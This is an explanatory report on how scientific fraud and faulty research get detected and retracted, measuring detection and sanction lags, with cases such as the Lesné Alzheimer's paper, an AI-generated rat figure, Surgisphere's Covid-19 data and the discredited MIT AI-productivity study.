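# How forged and low-quality digital content gets corrected: retractions, social media harms and the lessons for generative AI

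## What counts as correction, and how its speed is measured

Well before chatbots existed, digital tools made it easy to alter a photograph, invent a dataset or publish junk in bulk. Scientists, journalists, courts and regulators caught some of the people who did it. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, makes the same abuses easier still. People who expect society to contain them often argue that Photoshop also made forgery easy, and investigators still found the forgers. How reassuring that is depends on how long investigators took to find them and how much forgery went undetected.

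Self-correction is the process by which a field, an industry or a society finds false or harmful output, removes or marks it, and penalises those responsible. The people who find a fake rarely have the power to act on it, so it helps to measure the speed of correction in stages. *Detection lag* runs from the first appearance of the output to the first public, specific warning about it. *Sanction lag* runs from that warning to the first binding penalty, retraction or forced removal. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. *Clean-up* covers what happens afterwards to the remaining copies, citations and harm, and it often has no end date.

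Suppose a journal publishes a paper with a faked microscope image on 1 March 2015. On 1 March 2018 a reader posts a comment online showing that two panels of the image are identical, and on 1 September 2019 the journal retracts the paper. The detection lag is three years and the sanction lag is eighteen months. Other researchers still cite the paper in 2024, so the clean-up is unfinished more than four years after the retraction. From the publication and retraction dates alone, we could calculate the total of four and a half years, but not tell that the fault was public for the last third of that time.

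Critics raised concerns about the work of the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii in 2000. Public confirmation of the fraud, with a recommendation that journals retract 183 of his clinical trials, came in 2012, according to *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*. Critics had noticed the problem early, and the long delay was in establishing it and acting on it.

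### How a journal retracts a paper

Scientific publishing records dates better than most fields, so retractions provide the baseline for speed. The closest thing to common rules comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers.

Anyone can raise a concern. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Guidance for researchers on retractions in academic journals* (2010) notes that authors may ask an editor to retract their own article. Universities report the results of their inquiries. Many complaints come from sleuths, who look for faults in published papers, usually unpaid and outside any official inquiry.

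Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the journal's editor makes the final decision on a retraction unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. The publisher may help to investigate, make recommendations and co-sign the notice. This arrangement is meant to keep business interests out of the decision. An editor who is confident that a paper is unreliable does not have to wait for the author's university to finish investigating. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that editors judge whether the paper is credible and institutions judge whether the authors are to blame. Retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish anyone, so a journal can retract a paper over an honest mistake. Retraction still ends the sanction lag as defined above, because the paper loses its standing whether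 or not the authors agree.

Journals have milder options than retraction. A correction fixes a small error that does not affect the conclusions. An expression of concern is a notice that a paper is in doubt while an inquiry runs. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, retraction needs clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that misconduct took place, while credible but inconclusive evidence calls for an expression of concern. The 2025 rules also name paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality manuscripts, or authorship on them) and undisclosed use of AI as grounds for retraction. An authorship dispute is usually not grounds for retraction if nobody doubts the findings.

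COPE, which is not a regulator, asks for retraction "as soon as possible" in its guidelines but sets no deadline. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, said in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that the time needed for a decision varies too widely to set one. Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, found the timing guidance too vague. He said the notice can take many months to appear even after a journal has decided to retract.

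Expressions of concern should fill that gap, and COPE recommends one when an inquiry will take several months. Journals have seldom used them that way. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that only 40 of 887 retracted papers on microRNA, a class of small molecules studied as markers of disease, carried a correction or an expression of concern before the retraction. In *Concern noted*, Vaught, Jordan and Bastian (2017) looked at 300 biomedical papers that had received an expression of concern by August 2016. The notices came late, a median of 900 days after publication. By December 2016, journals had retracted a quarter of the papers, a median of 263 days after the notice.

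A retracted paper normally stays online. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, part of the rules that medical journal editors have agreed on, requires a clear label on every version and links in both directions between the paper and the retraction notice. Some publishers remove works from their sites altogether. Oppenlaender (2026) reports in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* that the computing society ACM keeps such works in a private "dark archive", so outsiders cannot check what it holds, and some removals may be missing from the statistics.

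### How long retraction takes

Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 research articles published between 1923 and 2023. Journals retracted a quarter of the papers within 285 days, half within 640 and three quarters within 1,387. A long tail of very slow cases raised the mean to about 1,045 days, nearly three years, with a standard deviation of 1,225 days. The slowest retraction took 81 years.

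That tail pulls the mean above the median. If journals retract five papers after 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 years, the median (the middle value) is 2 years, but the mean is 4. The median is the better guide to a typical retracted paper. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 2.0 years for papers from the last decade. The mean is arguably the better guide to damage, since a paper can mislead more people the longer it stands.

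Neither figure describes any particular publisher well. In Oppenlaender's comparison of 46,087 retractions, the median lag was 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society whose retractions are nearly all conference papers, 480 days at Hindawi and 1,568 days at PLoS. These medians are hard to read as a ranking, because a publisher that goes back and retracts faulty old papers raises its own median. The lag also varies with the type of fault. Joëts and Mignon found that data fabrication delays retraction, and in *Retractions in Rheumatology* the median was 18 months for misconduct and 13 months for data errors.

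All of these numbers measure the time from publication to retraction, so they combine detection and sanction. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, come much closer to measuring the sanction lag alone. Between November 2017 and April 2024 they wrote to editors and publishers about 891 suspect papers, explaining the apparent problems with each and asking for an investigation under COPE's procedure. The estimated median wait for a decision of any kind was 38 months. Only 13% of the papers got one within a year, whereas a British parliamentary committee had recommended two months. The complaints appear to have had merit, since 227 of the 263 papers with a decision were retracted or given an expression of concern. The wait is not quite the sanction lag as defined above, because the researchers sent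 their warnings by private e-mail. The sample is also narrow, with about three quarters of the papers from Egypt and all of them in one branch of medicine.

Still, 38 months for the second stage alone is far longer than the median of 640 days that Joëts and Mignon give for both stages together. The two studies cover different populations and also count differently. Joëts and Mignon included only papers that journals retracted, while Shivantha and colleagues also counted those still waiting.

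### Why recent years look faster than they are

Statisticians call a case right-censored when observation stops before the event has happened. Leaving such cases out makes recent lags look too short.

Suppose that each year journals publish 100 papers that deserve retraction, and that they always retract them at the same pace: 20 after one year, 20 after two, and so on until they retract the last 20 after five. By the end of 2025, they have retracted all 100 of the papers published at the end of 2015, with a mean lag of 3 years. They have retracted only 40 of the papers published at the end of 2023, with a mean lag of 1.5 years. Correction appears to have become twice as fast only because the 60 slower retractions are not yet in the records.

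The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which keeps unfinished cases in the count for as long as anyone has watched them. If *n*ᵢ cases are still waiting just before time *t*ᵢ, and *d*ᵢ of them end at that time, the estimated share still waiting at time *t* is

S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), taken over all *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*.

The median is the time at which S(*t*) falls to one half. For the 2023 papers in the example, S is 0.8 after one year and 0.8 × (1 − 20/80) = 0.6 after two. S has not yet fallen to one half, so there is no median yet.

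Shivantha and colleagues used this method, and their own records show why they needed it. This is how matters stood on 30 April 2024:

| Year of first e-mail | Papers flagged | Still without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 2020 | 62 | 16 (26%) |
| 2021 | 187 | 96 (51%) |
| 2022 | 351 | 273 (78%) |
| 2023 | 199 | 171 (86%) |

Journals had decided 28 of the cases from 2023, and every one of those decisions took sixteen months or less, simply because no more time had passed. Anyone who averaged the decided cases alone would conclude that journals had become brisk. (Twelve of the 28 decisions were that no action was needed.)

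The same method works for clean-up. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) measures the time from when a paper is both retracted and cited on Wikipedia until an editor corrects the citation, and treats citations still uncorrected on 24 October 2024 as right-censored.

This fix doesn't work for detection, because it requires a list of the cases still waiting, and nobody has a list of undetected bad papers. Joëts and Mignon also draw a Kaplan–Meier curve, but every paper in their sample was retracted, so the curve has to end at zero and shows only how fast journals retract the papers they do retract.

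This makes reports of progress hard to judge. In July 2013, Palmer's *Retractions Occurring More Quickly* covered a study in which the average time to retraction fell from 49.82 months before 2002 to 23.82 months afterwards. Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, called it "very good news", but the researchers had warned that recent papers in need of retraction might not have come to light yet. The length of the period studied also affects the average. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) gives a mean lag of 918 days for 15,461 retracted papers published between 2012 and 2021. This is lower than Joëts and Mignon's figure, but no paper in that sample could have waited decades for retraction.

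Venturini and colleagues were more careful, leaving out papers published after 2021 to give journals time to act. They still found that the median lag fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years recently, which they interpret as a sign of faster detection. Some of this fall was inevitable, because in data from October 2025 a paper from 2015 cannot show a lag of more than about ten years, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The rheumatology study, however, found no significant change, with medians of 21, 16 and 17 months for 2000–2009, 2010–2019 and 2020–2023. The safest reading seems to be that correction has become modestly faster in some fields.

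### Where the belief in self-correction comes from

The idea that science corrects itself is much older than these measurements. *The Shifting 'Self' of Science's Self-Governing Capacity* (Felt and Frantz, 2025) traces it through 898 articles on misconduct that *Science* and *Nature* published between 1980 and 2019. In the early 1980s, after several well-publicised frauds, the journals mostly treated cheating as a matter for scientists to handle themselves. The reasoning was that other scientists would try to repeat any important result, and would fail if it was false. At congressional hearings that Al Gore convened in 1981, officials of the US National Institutes of Health denied that fraud was a significant problem overall.

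A 1983 article in *Nature* said that the scientific process would probably expose fraud in the long run, but that this "certainly does not apply to the short run". An article in *Science* that year said nobody knew whether fraud was rare. The claim about the long run is difficult to refute, because a defender can always say that an undiscovered fake will be exposed later. Replication also often played little part in the early exposures. *Science* reported in 1981 that young laboratory assistants and rivals with private reasons for suspicion had done much of the detective work, and that some of them feared for their jobs.

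By 1992 *Science* was publishing calls to admit openly that science's self-correcting mechanisms were "insufficient to guard against dishonest research". Universities and funding agencies wrote codes of conduct and set up formal investigations, and integrity offices slowly gained standing. But the older confidence persisted. In 1994 *Nature* was still warning institutions that fraud "always does" come out eventually, so they should not cover it up.

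## Manipulated images in biology papers

Outsiders can check a published image for signs of forgery without repeating the experiment. Most scientific fraud cannot be checked this way, so if science corrects errors quickly anywhere, it should do so here.

### What a faked image looks like

Many of the disputed images are Western blots, which show how much of a particular protein a sample contains. A researcher loads extracts from several samples, such as healthy and diseased cells, into neighbouring lanes of a gel, and an electric current sorts the proteins in each lane by size. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest. That protein appears as a band, which is darker when there is more of it. As a loading control, the researcher also stains for a protein that should be equally plentiful in every lane, such as beta-actin,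 to check that the lanes hold equal amounts of material. The other common type of disputed image is the micrograph, a photograph taken through a microscope, often of stained cells or tissue.

Suppose a drug is meant to reduce a protein, but the real blot has equally dark bands with and without the drug. Lightening the drug-treated band in Photoshop, or replacing it with a faint band from a different experiment, makes the drug appear to work. Splicing together lanes from two gels is subtler, because every band may be genuine but their darkness is no longer comparable. (Cutting an irrelevant lane out of a single gel is acceptable if the authors mark the join.) With micrographs, a dishonest researcher can photograph one piece of healthy tissue twice, shifting or rotating the view slightly, and label one picture "healthy" and the other "injured, then treated". The drug then appears to have repaired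 the injury, even though neither picture was edited.

Real blots and tissue are full of accidental detail, such as specks, scratches and ragged edges. Two separate experiments won't produce the same specks in the same places, so a match reveals a copy. *The 1-h fraud detection challenge* recommends changing an image's brightness and contrast, which can expose the outline of a pasted box. An editor can also lay one panel over another in Photoshop and subtract one from the other, which turns identical areas completely black.

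Duplicated images are hard to find because there are so many panels to compare. A paper with 100 panels has 4,950 pairs, and checking for quarter-turns and mirror images raises the total to nearly 40,000 comparisons. Software can manage this because an image is a grid of numbers, which a program can search for similar areas. *Towards a Systematic Screening Tool for Quality Assurance and Semiautomatic Fraud Detection* takes this approach. Newer commercial tools also compare each figure with a database of images from earlier papers.

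### Two decades of screening

The Journal of Cell Biology (JCB) switched to electronic files in 2002. While formatting the figures of an accepted paper, staff noticed that someone had adjusted the intensity of a single band. The authors' original data showed that the change affected the interpretation, so the editors revoked the acceptance and began checking every image in every accepted paper. According to JCB's *History*, they have revoked the acceptance of about 1% of papers that had passed peer review. *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006) reported that 25% of all manuscripts accepted between 2002 and January 2006 had broken the journal's image rules in less serious ways, and that the authors settled most of those cases by supplying the originals.

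Few of the many journals that copied JCB's guidelines also copied its screening. Meanwhile, images featured in a growing share of cases at the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct inquiries in federally funded health research. The share rose from about 2.5% of cases opened in 1989–90 to 68% of those opened in 2007–08, according to Dror Kolodkin-Gal, who founded the image-checking company Proofig and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

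*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) gives a wider estimate of how many faulty images had reached print. Bik and her co-authors inspected by eye 20,621 papers containing the term "Western blot", published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. In 782 of them (3.8%), at least one figure contained an inappropriate duplication. In 230 of these, the same picture appeared twice under different labels, which could easily be a mix-up. In 356, the copy was shifted, rotated or flipped. In the other 196, the image itself showed signs of alteration, such as a band that appeared twice within one blot. Bik and her co-authors thought misconduct somewhat more likely where someone had moved or altered the copy, though they could not determine intent.

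The rate was below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then stayed close to or above 4%. Editing software had become widely available, and researchers were increasingly preparing figures themselves instead of leaving them to professional photographers. Some of the jump may be an illusion, because older figures often have a lower resolution that hides copying.

The true rate of image manipulation is almost certainly higher than 3.8%. The survey did not count splices or cleaned-up backgrounds, and erasing a band leaves no duplicate to find. JCB had the lowest rate of the 40 journals, 0.3%, compared with 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. This is good evidence for screening, but perhaps weaker than it looks, because journals with higher impact factors (more citations per paper) tended to have fewer duplications anyway.

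Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, checked 960 papers published in *Molecular and Cellular Biology* between 2009 and 2016 and found duplications in 59. These led to 41 corrections, 5 retractions and no action in 13 cases. They concluded that most of the duplications were mistakes in assembling figures. Even so, if the journal's retraction rate were typical, as many as 35,000 papers across the literature would be candidates for retraction.

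*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of treatments for early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleed around the brain. The team became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, yet no effective therapy exists for patients. They checked 608 papers by eye and with Imagetwin, a tool whose database grew to about 75 million scientific images during the project. They found problems in 243 of the papers, nearly all involving images, and abandoned the original review. The faulty papers dated from 2008 to 2023, and 95% of them had received no earlier warning.

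They posted the problems on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and reported them to the journals. By the end of July 2025 the results compared with those at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* as follows:

| | *Molecular and Cellular Biology* | Brain-injury studies |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers | 59 | 243 |
| Corrected | 41 (69%) | 55 (23%) |
| Retracted | 5 (8%) | 19 (8%) |
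| Expression of concern or "under investigation" label | 0 | 12 (5%) |
| No action | 13 (22%) | 157 (65%) |

Journals retracted about the same share of papers in both cases, but the share they corrected differed widely. *Molecular and Cellular Biology* was handling papers it had published itself, whereas Aquarius and colleagues were outsiders who had to persuade many publishers. Some of the 157 papers may still get a decision, since the software search had begun less than eighteen months earlier. But nine of the 55 corrected papers still had faults.

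Journals can resolve image problems in less time before publication than after it. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the 15 journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) from March 2023 to March 2024. The journals screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts and found duplications in 248. Another 162 had unacknowledged splices or unevenly enhanced images. A specialist checked each alert from the Imagetwin software by eye and again in Photoshop before anyone contacted the authors. Most of the problems were unintentional and easy to fix, and the journals revoked only six acceptances. Staff spent an average of 1.5 hours resolving a problem before publication, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. ASM now runs the check when authors submit a revision, so that editors no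 longer have to withdraw an acceptance.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found duplication in 9.4% of the manuscripts they screened with Imagetwin. They give the rate as 3.9%, a percentage of all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those they did not screen, and take it as a sign that little has changed since the 2016 survey. That survey covered only papers that mention Western blots, so 9.4% is the fairer comparison. Either duplication has become more common or the software detects more than people do.

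Imagetwin's advantage is that it can compare papers by unrelated authors, which no reader of a single paper could do. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026) reported that a journal had retracted a 2019 study of diabetic rats containing images that also appeared in 23 unrelated papers. But in the ASM trial Imagetwin could not assess graphs or line drawings, and Aquarius and colleagues found some duplicates by eye that it had missed. If someone cheats by photographing two parts of the same tissue that do not overlap, neither the tool nor a human reader can prove it.

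### An Alzheimer's paper and a cartoon rat

On 16 March 2006, *Nature* published *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory*, by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and six co-authors. Amyloid-beta is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The paper reported that one form of it, Aβ*56, accumulated in genetically engineered mice as their memory declined, and that injecting it impaired the memory of rats. *Most significant scientific retraction?* recounts that many researchers embraced Aβ*56 as a more specific target because drugs that removed amyloid from the brain had failed.

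On 14 July 2022, *Nature* added an editor's note to *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly*, advising readers to use its results with caution. By 2024 the paper had nearly 2,500 citations. That year Ashe, the senior author, wrote on PubPeer that several figures had clearly been manipulated, and that she had not known this until 2022 (*Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images*). *Nature* retracted the paper on 24 June 2024. *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) lists signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and adds that the surviving records cannot verify the data. Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction, Lesné disagreed, and one did not reply to the editors.

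If we take the editor's note as the first public warning, detection took 16 years and four months, and the sanction took another 23 months. For retracted papers in general, the median for both stages together is under two years. *Retraction notice to cognitive effects* later retracted another paper, by Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, because one of its images appeared to duplicate an image from the 2006 paper.

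A paper with an AI-generated drawing of a rat stayed in the literature for a much shorter time. *Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway* (Guo, Dong and Hao, 2024) reviewed research on sperm stem cells and was published in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* on 13 February 2024. One figure showed a rat with a penis that towered over its body, with labels including "testtomcels" and "dck" (Popular Science, *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*). The paper openly credited the image generator Midjourney, and an editor and two peer reviewers let the figure through.

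Two days after publication, people were sharing the article on X, according to *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis*, a post on Elisabeth Bik's blog, Science Integrity Digest. The journal retracted the article on 16 February, three days after publication. In its notice, *Retraction* (2024), the journal mentions concerns about the AI-generated figures and thanks the readers who contacted it.

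Anyone can see that the rat is wrong, but spotting a copied band requires comparing panels closely, and in 2006 few journals employed anybody to do that. The rat was also easier to investigate. It was an illustration in a review article, so there were no laboratory records to check, and the authors had already named the software, so an editor could decide by looking at the page. A duplicated blot might be an honest mix-up, so the editor has to ask for the originals, which may no longer exist after sixteen years, and hear from co-authors who may disagree with each other. The Alzheimer's paper also mattered far more, because other groups had built research on its findings.

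A convincing forgery may never be flagged, so the cases that journals resolve quickly are a poor guide to how well they catch fakes in general.

Even the retracted rat article has not disappeared entirely. Its page shows 31 citations and about 500,000 views, roughly four times as many views as the retraction notice. Some of those citations probably come from papers about AI blunders rather than papers that relied on the article.

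### Penalties

Authors lose a publication when it is retracted, but whether they face heavier penalties depends largely on who paid for the research. In the United States, a misconduct finding by the Office of Research Integrity can lead to a period of supervision or exclusion from federal grants. The Scholarly Kitchen mentions David Panka, whom the office censured over manipulated images in three papers.

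Institutions can also have to pay over manipulated images. In January 2024 Sholto David, a molecular biologist and sleuth, published a blog post about signs of image manipulation in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The Wall Street Journal's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations* reports that the institute then sought to retract six studies and correct 31 others. Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) recounts that David sued about three months after his first post. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

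In December 2025, Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million to settle the government's allegations. According to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that its researchers had used six National Institutes of Health grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some of the images were rotated, magnified or stretched. It also admitted that a supervising researcher had not exercised enough oversight, and that another researcher had obtained four grants after discussing a paper in the applications without disclosing that some of its images and data were misrepresented or duplicated. The settlement included no finding of liability. David's share was $2.625 million, or 17.5%.

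The settlement came about 23 months after the blog post, much the same as the sanction lag for the Alzheimer's paper, even with a lawsuit and federal investigators involved. The case shows that a sleuth can sometimes be paid well, but the False Claims Act applies only to false claims on US government money. Of the papers that Aquarius and colleagues flagged, 88% had a corresponding author at an institution in China, so the Act could not apply to most of them unless American grants had also paid for the work.

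### Images made with AI

Screening tools like those ASM uses check for copying, because for twenty years most known forgers started from a real image. An AI generator can produce a new image of a blot or tissue sample that matches nothing in any database, so a search for duplicates won't detect it.

In August 2025, Chaturvedi and colleagues considered the tools available for detecting such images directly too unreliable. A year later, experts told Times Higher Education (*New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, 2026) that newer detectors could help but were struggling to keep up with the scale and complexity of the problem. Bik said she was "very worried". In *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, Li (2026) explains that many detectors recognise only the kinds of pattern in their training data, so developers have to collect new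 examples and retrain them whenever a new generator appears. Li is most concerned about realistic images with a few subtly false details.

Several of the publicly known cases involve more obvious mistakes. On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man whose lungs had been damaged in a forest fire. A commenter on PubPeer noticed that the tape measure in the picture started at 30 or 40 and that its numbers were out of order. The journal retracted the item on 29 April. In the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026), the authors state that they had used an AI tool to move the ruler and had not known the journal's policy on image manipulation.

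The authors maintain that the clinical content is unchanged and that they have sent the journal the original images. According to an editor's note in Gizmodo's *Black Gunk Found in Man’s Lungs Exposes an Even Darker Side* (2026), neither the journal nor the authors have described the clinical findings as inaccurate. The journal allows authors to use AI in preparing their material, but these authors had not disclosed their use of it. The retraction was quick, but the authors admitted the alteration, so it is weak evidence of how fast a journal would deal with an invented patient.

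Rulers also raised suspicion about a cancer study that the *Journal of Translational Medicine* had published online on 22 December 2025. *医学实验图片疑似AI生成？* (Xiong and Feng, 2026) reports that in November 2026 readers pointed out that the rulers in the study's photographs had twelve divisions to the centimetre. The authors' address also placed Changsha in "Human" instead of Hunan. By 17 November the hospital named in the paper and the provincial authorities were investigating, but nobody had established that AI made the images. The errors had been publicly visible for almost eleven months, and a forger who checked the rulers before submitting could have avoided that clue.

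Some publishers are trying to establish where an image came from instead of guessing whether it is fake. PLOS asks authors to deposit the original, uncropped images of their blots. This helps against someone who edited a real blot, but a forger could generate the "original" too. In March 2025 The Scholarly Kitchen described a stronger method, which the equipment maker Cytiva had built into some of its gel and blot scanners. The scanner attaches an encrypted hash, a code calculated from the image file, and free software can confirm that nobody has changed the file since the scan. Publishers were considering a small pilot of a similar system at the time. A valid hash would rule out editing in Photoshop or generation in Midjourney, but it would not show what the researcher had put in each lane.

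## Two invented datasets: Surgisphere and the MIT materials study

Invented data are harder to detect in a published paper than a doctored photograph, because medical and economic studies usually print only averages and percentages, not the records behind them. Even so, the Surgisphere study was discredited in thirteen days and the MIT materials study in about six months. Both became famous almost as soon as they appeared, which attracted critics who knew enough to doubt them.

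### The Lancet's hydroxychloroquine study

In the spring of 2020, many doctors were giving Covid-19 patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, without good evidence that it worked. On 22 May *The Lancet* published an analysis of hospital records by Mandeep Mehra, a professor at Harvard Medical School, and three co-authors. The analysis covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, according to the review *Antimalarial and cytotoxic drugs on COVID-19 and the cardiovascular burden*. In the analysis, patients who had taken hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine had higher rates of death and dangerous heart rhythms. The records came from Surgisphere, an Illinois company whose founder and chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the co-authors.

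The World Health Organization (WHO) paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its international trial of Covid-19 treatments. The British medicines regulator asked researchers to pause recruitment to every hydroxychloroquine trial in the country, and France halted its trials too. These trials assigned patients to the drug at random, so they could have shown whether it helped or harmed. The *Lancet* study only compared patients whose doctors had chosen the drug with patients whose doctors had not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

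CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* reported that scientists were expressing doubts on social media within days. On 28 May, James Watson, a statistician at an Oxford tropical medicine unit, and colleagues (2020) listed ten concerns in *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel*. The companion letter, *Open Letter NEJM*, gives the number of signatories to the fourth version as 201.

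Several of the concerns needed no access to the records:

- The paper reported more deaths in five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded in the same period.
- In Africa, nearly 25% of the continent's Covid-19 cases and 40% of its deaths would have to have occurred in hospitals with sophisticated electronic records, able to log an abnormal heart rhythm lasting six seconds.
- Average doses of hydroxychloroquine were 100 mg above the level that American regulators recommended, although 66% of the data came from North America.
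- In Australia, 49 patients had supposedly received chloroquine and 50 hydroxychloroquine, but chloroquine is hard to obtain there and needs special authorisation.
- Patients and treatments barely varied between continents. The share of patients on antiviral drugs, for instance, ran only from 38.4% to 40.8%.

Any one of these could have been an honest mistake. Surgisphere said it had accidentally put an Asian hospital in the Australian group. The authors also replaced the table that contained the suspiciously uniform figures. They said they had printed statistically adjusted numbers instead of the raw ones, and that the findings had not changed. Watson told The BMJ's *Covid-19* that this correction addressed only one of the ten points.

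Only the underlying records could settle the matter, and Mehra had already told the critics that agreements with governments and hospitals ruled out sharing them. He and the two other authors who did not work for Surgisphere then arranged an independent audit with Desai's consent. As Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explain in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset or its client contracts, citing confidentiality, and the auditors withdrew. *The Lancet* published an expression of concern on 2 June and retracted the paper on 4 June at the three authors' request, according to Healio's *Lancet retracts controversial hydroxychloroquine covid19 study on hydroxychloroquine* (2020). The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Covid-19 study that relied on Surgisphere's data.

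Counting from the open letter, the detection lag was six days and the sanction lag seven, compared with a median of 640 days for both stages together among retracted papers. One reason for the speed is that nobody had to prove fraud. In the retraction notice, the three authors say they can no longer vouch for the data, but they do not call them invented. A paper is easy to retract when its lead author no longer vouches for the data. In a statement quoted by The Rheumatologist, Mehra apologised and admitted that he had not checked carefully enough whether the data were suitable.

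The trials restarted before the retraction. Offord reports in *Concerns build about Surgisphere Corporation's dataset* that WHO announced on 3 June that it would resume testing hydroxychloroquine, so its pause lasted twelve days at most. On 17 June WHO stopped that arm of the trial again, this time because of real evidence. The review *COVID-19: molecular targets, drug repurposing and new avenues for drug discovery* reports that the British RECOVERY trial had assigned 1,542 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care, and found no significant difference in deaths after 28 days. The *Lancet* paper was therefore right that the drug did not help, but the randomised trial did not show the large rise in deaths that the paper had reported.

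### The MIT materials study

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* as a preprint, a paper shared before peer review. It described an experiment in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed American company (Toner-Rodgers, 2024). The company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed recipes for new materials, introducing it to randomly chosen teams in three waves from May 2022. This would have let him compare teams that had the tool with teams that were still waiting.

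The MIT study claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes using the new materials. It also claimed that the best tenth of scientists increased their output by 81% while the bottom third gained little, and that job satisfaction fell for 82% of the scientists.

Two of MIT's most prominent economists promoted the work. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, point out that the findings fitted neither man's views. Autor hoped AI would narrow the gap between more and less skilled workers, and Acemoglu doubted it would make workers much more productive. A witness cited the paper in congressional testimony that November, and *Nature* covered it a few weeks later.

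Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, e-mailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025 to question the paper's integrity. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date. He could think of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, Corning and 3M, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 31 January Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com, which anyone could have used to send e-mails that seemed to come from the company. The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address. In February the two professors took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee.

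MIT announced on 16 May, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the author was no longer at the university. Citing student privacy law, it has not explained what its inquiry found. Toner-Rodgers told other students that he had obtained real data from a company and had faked only the agreement to use it, after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or given him data. The public evidence that he made up the whole study is therefore circumstantial, but there is a lot of it.

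The four months between Elkan's e-mail and MIT's statement were harmful because the doubts stayed private. On 10 January, five days after the e-mail, Daniel (2025) still wrote on an MIT website, in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, that Acemoglu and Autor had "raved" about the research. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a materials science workshop on 5 March. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two later official publications that cited it, one from the Congressional Research Service on 27 March and one from the European Central Bank on 1 April.

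A few people had asked questions publicly before MIT did. The Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud* (2025) recounts its writer's question about how a first-year student found time to classify 3,000 sets of laboratory notes from unfamiliar fields. Others told the writer in 2024 that even asking breached etiquette, although many researchers were sharing doubts in private. The detection lag was a matter of weeks if those questions count as a specific warning, and nearly six months if they don't.

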